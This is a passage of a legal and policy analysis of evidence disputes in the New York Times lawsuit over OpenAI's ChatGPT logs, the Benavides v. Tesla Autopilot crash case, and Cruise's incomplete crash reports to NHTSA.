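In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told the court whether it would do so. Wang then ordered the company to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

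OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample. Three days later, in a second *Order*, Wang (2025) answered that user deletions could make the remaining conversations unrepresentative. Wang gave the hypothetical example of a user who finds a way to read *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the chats.

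User deletions can make copied articles look rarer than they were. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million conversations, or 0.1 per cent, contain copied articles. If users delete half of those and a tenth of the rest, copied articles appear in only about 0.056 per cent of the remaining conversations. Taking a larger sample of what remains would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

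OpenAI (2025) replied in June that nobody had shown that users behaved this way. It said the order forced it to break promises to hundreds of millions of people, whose chats included medical worries, business secrets and relationship details, and that compliance would take months of engineering. It denied deleting anything because of the lawsuit and pointed out that it had described its retention practices to the *Times* in February 2024, ten months before the newspaper objected. *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*, however, reports that the publishers said it took them 11 months to learn of the deletions.

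On 26 June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. That inference is plausible. Wang had also approved a test comparing deleted chats with retained ones, which was the right way to settle the question, but the result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' later motion.

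OpenAI had a better argument about the API. Its business customers could not select individual records to delete, so they could not have used deletion to hide what they had done. But all API records expired after 30 days, so there was no large store of older records to sample instead.

The *Stipulation and Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's general duty to keep preserving chats as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had named. Both sides kept their ordinary duties under Rule 37(e). The compromise is a sensible model for AI incidents, where a court could start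 with a broad hold and narrow it once the parties know which accounts or agents matter.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November, it asked the court to let the parties discuss narrowing the logs this way (OpenAI, 2025). The publishers called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

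Stein affirmed that decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Anonymising the chats and restricting who could read them protected users without letting OpenAI decide which of its own records counted as evidence.

But removing identifying details can damage evidence. News Plaintiffs say OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for each conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the fact-gathering period ended, but it still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains. OpenAI had argued that, on the publishers' own figures, at least 99.994 per cent of the data it was preserving would be irrelevant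 to their claims. At that rate, 20 million conversations would contain at most 1,200 relevant ones, and hiding a publisher's name could easily make one of them impossible to find.

The sample had also changed since its selection. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10 per cent of the sample, though these figures add up to closer to 9. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. A certified hash of the delivered files would match on every copy and so would not reveal the replacements. News Plaintiffs could detect them because the parties had fixed the selection before OpenAI delivered the files.

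### The spoliation claim

In late 2025 the publishers asked the court to consider sanctions (*News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*), and the two sides were still arguing over the missing logs in January 2026 (Lidgett, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, 2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off a decision on sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers filed a much longer motion in July.

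The plaintiffs allege that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API records, and on at least 24 occasions compressed older logs so that nobody could search them. They say it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They also accuse it of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its logs. By June 2023, they say, it had already assembled 78 million anonymised conversations and built tools to search them. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work, and to tell the jury about the deletions.

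OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the motion misdescribes events and relies on routine practices in heavily contested litigation. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample.

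Some of the allegations are weaker than others. Compression makes data harder to use, but Rule 37(e) concerns lost information, and OpenAI's own engineer described retrieving and decompressing logs to build the sample. The publishers say that OpenAI took no steps to obey the preservation order, but the October 2025 agreement, which they joined, refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. The deletion policy is also weak evidence of a secret plan, because OpenAI had described it to the *Times* in a letter.

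Deleting conversations already chosen for the sample is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew exactly which records the other side wanted. Its older collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations cannot fully replace them because, according to the publishers, those collections contain no chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. OpenAI produced another set that includes some such chats, but only in May 2026, after the period for gathering facts had ended. If the court finds that these deletions broke its order, it can impose serious sanctions under Rule 37(b) without finding that OpenAI meant to destroy evidence.

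The publishers could inspect the training data only on OpenAI's computers in a single room in San Francisco. They told the court that in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. An investigator who works on a copy held by the other side can lose the analysis as well as the evidence, even if only by accident.

The court had not decided the main copyright questions as of 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). No ruling on the July sanctions motion has been reported, so it remains undecided whether OpenAI's deletions amounted to spoliation.

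## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data recovered from the car

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a second copy of the disputed data existed outside Tesla, on a computer the police had taken from the wrecked car. The plaintiffs needed more than five years to obtain and read it. The publishers suing OpenAI, by contrast, had no copy of the chats that OpenAI deleted.

### The crash and the snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took it to 62 mph (100 km/h). McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides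 Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists these facts as undisputed.

The evidence dispute concerned a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer gathers its data into one package after a crash, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, where software unpacks it and spreads the contents across several servers. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an augmented video, which shows what the car's software was detecting and planning before the crash. An event data recorder can't show this because it records only a short list of measurements, such as speed.

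McGee's car uploaded its snapshot automatically, and Tesla's system sent back a confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Witnesses described this as standard practice. An unlinked file's contents normally remain until new data overwrite them, but an ordinary search of the car would no longer find the file. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that Tesla had all the data within minutes of the crash. Electrek quotes the trial transcript in *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an article highly critical of the company.

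### The visit to the service centre

Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether the police needed a subpoena. He said the lawyer told him a letter would be enough and dictated what to put in it, so that the company holding the evidence worded the request for it. The plaintiffs later alleged that Tesla had steered Riso away from asking for the snapshot.

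About two months after the crash, Riso took two computers from the car to a Tesla service centre, where one of the company's lawyers had arranged a meeting. The media control unit ran the central touchscreen, and the Autopilot control unit held the unlinked snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and downloaded some data to Riso's thumb drive, but told Riso that the data were corrupted.

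The technician later said under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. Moore told the jury that switching the unit on had put the snapshot at risk, because doing so starts automatic processes that can include a software update. An investigator following the usual forensic procedure would have copied the unit's storage before switching it on.

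### A search that found nothing

Benavides Leon's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. They began asking Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023.

Tesla told the court that it had searched its servers and found diagnostic logs and video from the forward-facing camera, but no snapshot. Its system normally lists an incoming snapshot in an index under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files and lists them again under a number for the trip. Tesla said it could find neither number and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

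That conclusion did not follow, because the index would also have returned nothing if Tesla's software had failed to list the snapshot or if someone had later removed the entry. Tesla had found other data from the same crash, which might have prompted it to search the storage directly.

In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented video that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to write up this instruction and returned to court in May, when Tesla said it had already produced all the log data it had. The judge had no evidence contradicting the company's statement, and the dispute seemed to be over.

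### Reading the computer

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol still had. They consulted a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Greentheonly told the *Post* that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. He said he strongly opposed this because it was what he would have advised if he had wanted to destroy the evidence.

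The two sides eventually agreed on terms for copying the storage and inspected the units together on 30 October. Tesla recovered more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. Greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's storage and within minutes found data that the car had marked for deletion. He also found the car's record that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire package, and Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

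The record that the upload was confirmed mattered as much as the snapshot. Without it, Tesla could have accepted that the car created a snapshot but maintained that the upload had failed. The car kept its own record of the upload, which Tesla could not alter while the police had the computer.

### What the data showed

By June 2025 the two sides agreed that the car had detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It had also recognised that the drivable road was ending. It gave McGee no audible warning of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes.

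The table puts the main detections in order, assuming that the car held a steady 62 mph.

| Before the impact | Distance | Time left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the intersection | at least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | McGee |
| Radar detected the Tahoe | over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Plaintiffs' reading of the logs |
| The software marked a vehicle | about 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | Augmented video |
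| Autopilot switched itself off | about 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Undisputed in court |
| The software marked a pedestrian | about 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | Augmented video |

A car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the car had braked as soon as the software marked a vehicle, it might have stopped just in time or at least hit the Tahoe much more slowly. A warning at that point would probably have come too late, because drivers commonly take a second or more to react. If the plaintiffs read the logs correctly, the radar detection came early enough for a useful warning.

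These figures do not establish that the car was defective. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that its emergency braking covered only objects in the car's lane and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Moore himself had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

Both sides found support in the recovered data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that it was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Brett Schreiber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

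Even with the complete data, the two sides disagreed about who or what was controlling the car's speed. McGee had pressed the accelerator lightly enough for Autopilot to stay on in some form, but they disputed whether this had disabled its speed control and emergency braking. Law360 reported that Tesla's accident expert told jurors McGee had overridden Autopilot for the last 75 seconds. The two sides also counted the warnings differently. The June 2025 order includes a statement that McGee received no further alerts in the last 66 seconds, but also says that a visual alert appeared when Autopilot switched off. Tesla later counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds.

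Other records reflected badly on both McGee and Tesla. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

No log could show whether McGee would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would not have. McGee admitted that watching the road was the driver's job, but testified that he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The jury had to decide how far Tesla's design had encouraged his inattention.

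### Tesla's explanation

Tesla called its failure to find the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said it had searched the usual places in good faith and had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery method that the plaintiffs' consultant used. Smith told the *Post* that the company had been "clumsy" but had not acted improperly, and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm".

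Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that jurors watched a deposition in which a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been permanently deleted or moved.

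Such testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. Perhaps someone deleted the assembled package or its index entry while the unpacked files remained on other servers, but that is a guess. Even a deliberate deletion may not have been meant to hide evidence, because companies clear out old data for many reasons. A reliable record of who had deleted or moved files on those servers might have shown what happened.

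The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had interfered with the police investigation, tried to delete the server copy, and tried to overwrite the copy in the car once they had access to it. Their lawyer Adam Boumel told the *Post* that too much had gone wrong for it to be unintentional.

### What the judge and jury decided

District Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the allegations in April 2025, three months before trial. The plaintiffs wanted her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. To impose either sanction, she would have had to find that Tesla had been wilfully disobedient or acted in bad faith, that this had harmed the plaintiffs' case, and that no lesser penalty would be adequate.

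Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld data wilfully or tried to destroy it. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, testing and evaluating the snapshot and video, including lawyers' and experts' fees. She wrote that the late disclosure had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, since they now had the data and enough time to prepare.

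The plaintiffs had the data because their own experts had recovered it. If the experts had failed, the plaintiffs' case would have suffered much more, but they would have had no proof that Tesla ever received the snapshot. Tesla had already offered to reimburse the plaintiffs, so the order itself gave companies in its position only a weak incentive to search harder.

In a different lawsuit, another judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully. That order, dated 23 October 2025 and quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), concerned the late production of other documents. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes the finding to *Benavides*.

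At the trial in July, Bloom let the jury hear about the missing data. Tesla says three witnesses testified only about that. After both sides had presented their evidence, she ruled that the missing data could not support punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects, and she refused Tesla's request for a corrective instruction or a mistrial.

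In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The jury did not say how much the data dispute influenced its decision, and the following explanations come from people who were not jurors. Tesla's motion quotes Cummings telling the press that jurors awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. A person familiar with the company's thinking told the *Post* that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Philip Koopman, an engineer not involved in the case, pointed instead to the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, weak driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

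### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It said she had made three errors in what she let the jury hear, and that admitting the data evidence was the most serious. The jury had considered strict liability claims, which depend on whether a product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. Tesla argued that its handling of files after the crash could not make a 2019 car more or less defective.

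That argument has some force. A jury that believed Tesla had hidden the data could infer that the company thought it was damaging. But the jury would first have to reject the innocent explanation. Bloom had not found enough evidence to reject it, although a jury may weigh the same evidence differently.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge rejected Tesla's motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

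The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia and several business groups backed Tesla in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argued that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards and tried to reduce the risks. It relied on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash. Bloom had distinguished that case because it appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them.

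The foundation also argues that any punitive award must be smaller. Florida's statutory cap of three times Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce it to about $128 million, and the constitutional limit the foundation proposes would reduce it to about $43 million. Neither reduction would affect the finding that Tesla was partly at fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been reported by early December.

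### Why the snapshot came to light

The plaintiffs could prove Tesla wrong because the police had kept a computer from the car. After an ordinary crash, an insurer often writes the car off and sells it. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on vehicle-data cases, described in a webinar reported by Insurance Journal insurers' salvage sales that had left parts "strewn all over North America". Even in police custody, the snapshot survived partly by luck, because a software update at the service centre might have overwritten it.

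The computer would have been of little use without someone who could read its data. Greentheonly had learned how by taking apart units from other damaged Teslas, without the company's help. He told the *Post* that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If he is right, a car's owner or the police could have the computer from a crashed car and still depend on Tesla to read it.

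The court's power to compel evidence achieved little at first, because Tesla could answer that it had nothing more. Once the plaintiffs had the forensic copy, the company had to explain itself under threat of sanctions, and its engineers' testimony became part of a public trial. Lawsuits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement before trial, as Condon and Krisher (2025) noted in *Tesla's Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*. This one might have too if Tesla had accepted the plaintiffs' $60 million settlement offer, which Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla has since settled several other cases over fatal crashes, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*.

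### The same dispute without a car

Suppose the freight company sues, and the developer says it searched for the transcript by the agent's run number and found nothing. A judge could order disclosure, just as the judges in Tesla's case could. But the police would have no wrecked machine in storage, because the agent ran on servers that the developer still controls and uses.

If the freight company could trace the network address in its own log to the developer, that would cast doubt on a claim that the run never happened, but it would not explain what the agent was doing there. A log head held by a witness would be more like the car's record of Tesla's confirmation, because it would show that the developer had once had a log. Only another copy of the transcript could supply the log's contents, and probably nobody else would have one if the developer had been running the agent for its own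 purposes.

Independent experts would also be harder to find. Outsiders can learn how a Tesla computer stores data by buying a damaged one, but they have no similar way to study an AI developer's internal storage system. Most of the people who know where a missing transcript might be would therefore be the developer's own engineers.

The judge could appoint an outside expert to search the developer's storage directly instead of relying on the developer's index. Most judges would want a specific reason to doubt the developer's search before ordering something so intrusive, and in *Benavides* that reason came from data recovered from the car.

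## Cruise and the difference between a record and a report

In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs spent years trying to get crash data that Tesla said it could not find. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had complete video of its worst crash within five hours and sent it to NHTSA the same day. But its first two written reports to the agency left out the most serious thing the video showed.

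### The crash and the recordings

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) published the report in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, according to Luu's detailed notes on the law firm's report. The car stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the software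 registered as a faulty speed sensor.

The car sent its recordings in stages. A 14-second video, available within minutes, showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, after staff had taken the car to a Cruise facility. Nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the system had finished processing the rest of the car's data. By then Cruise's incident database also held a contractor's photographs of the scene, including a trail of blood on the street.

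### Who knew, and when

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in an online incident channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and Wood said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

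Not everyone at Cruise knew about the dragging yet. The chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that he still did not know about it when he left an 11:30 meeting with regulators.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, which the Nissan had caused. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They did not yet know that this was misleading. Senior communications staff knew by the end of the 6:45 meeting, but the team kept giving reporters the statement well into the afternoon. Cruise dropped it on 13 October, after a lawyer objected. A week earlier, Forbes had reported the dragging, based on a local politician's account.

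### A video without commentary

Cruise planned to play the full video to regulators, let it "speak for itself," and take any questions. While preparing for the NHTSA call, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the biggest issue, and the team drafted an answer in case the agency asked about it.

Wood played the video from a home computer with a poor connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two people on the call recalled that Wood once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and predicted NHTSA would have questions once it received the complete copy.

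The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had its meeting an hour later. Several Cruise employees said that Wood played the full video, again with glitches. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed. An examination of Wood's computer confirmed that it held the full video but did not confirm that Wood had played it. Cruise could not establish what it had shown the DMV the morning after the crash, even though it had footage of the crash itself from nine cameras.

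That afternoon, Wood showed the video to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department without technical trouble. According to Luu, Cruise did not bring up the dragging there either, but the officials saw it and asked about it. This supports Cruise's claim that it was not trying to hide the video, and it also shows how much the plan depended on a working connection and attentive viewers. A Cruise vice president who helped present the video to the mayor's office said she noticed the car move again but not that it was dragging someone.

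Other evidence is less flattering. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had left the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had asked about the car's movement. A second employee confirmed hearing a similar account.

### Three written reports

NHTSA required a written report within a day of such a crash and updates after 10 and 30 days. The report had to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

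A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The reviewers changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting", but nobody discussed the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm, 57 minutes after sending NHTSA the full video.

For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to cover the whole incident, found nothing new in the database and reported that there were no updates, although Forbes had published its story several days earlier. Cruise's procedures did not require anyone to review a report that the paralegal considered unchanged.

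An NHTSA official told Cruise on 13 October that the agency had learned of the dragging by watching the video. Cruise corrected its written account only in early November, after General Motors pressed it to. One company lawyer thought the 30-day report could still omit the dragging because a separate recall report would cover it. The chief legal officer insisted on including it. Cruise added that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", but did not give the distance.

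### Mistake or obstruction

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm had wide access to internal messages and criticised its clients severely, which gives the finding some weight. But it was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators.

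The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. It said Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. In December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise employees said the CPUC had turned down an offer to see the full video.

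In November 2024 Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The wording follows Section 1519 of the criminal code. The charge concerned the written report, and prosecutors accepted that employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and had supplied the full video that afternoon.

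Prosecutors and the law firm largely agreed on the facts but differed on intent. The question of intent never went to trial, and a company may admit a charge because fighting it would cost more. Cruise also sent NHTSA the video an hour before the report, which is evidence against an intent to conceal the dragging. But the draft report went for approval to the deputy general counsel who had called the car's second movement the biggest issue that morning, so the paralegal's ignorance cannot fully explain the omission. Some employees said they thought the report needed to cover only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with a request for post-crash details.

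The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) gives the amounts.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of its driverless permit |
| CPUC | $112,500 in a settlement over allegations of a cover-up |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash |
| Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

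Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets their terms. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually to the U.S. Attorney's Office. If it failed to do so, prosecutors could pursue the charge. They said they were lenient partly because Cruise had cooperated, which included publishing the law firm's findings and sharing some privileged documents, and because the employees it held responsible had left.

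The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The company paused all operations, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off many of its staff.

### The Standing General Order

Cruise filed its reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. It applies only to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, currently 106. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

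NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the crash-reporting requirements, effective 16 June 2025. The amendment followed reports that advisers to the incoming Trump administration wanted to scrap the programme, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025).

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
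|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Other automated-driving crashes | Monthly | Monthly, but many minor ones exempt |
| New information | Updates at set intervals and whenever material facts changed | An update the following month, only if certain details change |

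The deadlines run from when the company receives notice of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Some companies had also argued that haste made reports less accurate. That is plausible in general, but haste does not explain Cruise's omission, because the company repeated it a week later.

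Cruise's ten-day update was useless, but the 30-day report at least gave someone a reason to look again. The current order drops scheduled updates and requires a company to update the narrative only when it has notice of "materially new or materially different information". Cruise could have argued that the dragging was not new, since its staff had known about it before they filed the first report. Under a separate instruction, a company that discovers an error should tell NHTSA as soon as possible.

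In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and sought approval to collect the reports for three more years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also mentions a plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* notes that the new rule might cover more kinds of incident and require companies to report fleet size and miles traveled.

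Some commenters wanted independent checks on the reports, including "cryptographic audit ledgers". NHTSA replied that these were outside the scope of an incident-reporting scheme and that verification would delay information it needed quickly. It also consults police reports, news stories and complaints, and can demand a company's underlying data. Delay is a reasonable objection to verifying first reports, but NHTSA could still verify a sample later. A tamper-evident ledger would not have helped with Cruise's report, because the video was intact and the omission was in the written narrative.

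### Redacted narratives

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may claim that three parts are confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To redact a narrative, the company puts brackets around the sensitive words and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The public version replaces the bracketed text with a notice of redaction. NHTSA can reject a claim, but it removes everything companies have claimed as confidential from the data it publishes.

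The case for redaction is that a narrative can reveal how a company's technology works. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. That distinction seems right, because the range of a car's radar might help a competitor, but a bystander could have seen the car move again with someone underneath.

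NHTSA still receives the full narrative, so redaction mainly affects researchers, injured people and state governments. The agency says federal law prevents it from giving confidential information even to state transport departments. If a public narrative describes a car hitting a pedestrian and then has one redacted sentence, a reader cannot tell whether that sentence describes a sensor or the car dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Readers of the redacted 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents face the same problem.

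### Late reports from Tesla

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the timing to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed (Carrier Management, 2025).

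NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication modules in the cars had affected some of them. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had recognised that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and was reviewing the older data. The agency asked whether that review was complete. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver, and how Tesla treated complaints and lawsuits that its own data did not support.

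If a data source had failed and the company had then worked through the backlog, one would expect a batch of old crashes. But "notice" under the order includes information received in any form, including electronically. If the crash data had reached Tesla's servers and its software had failed to flag it, the reporting period had arguably already begun. In *Benavides*, too, Tesla had crash data on its servers that its index did not show. No outcome of the inquiry has been reported.

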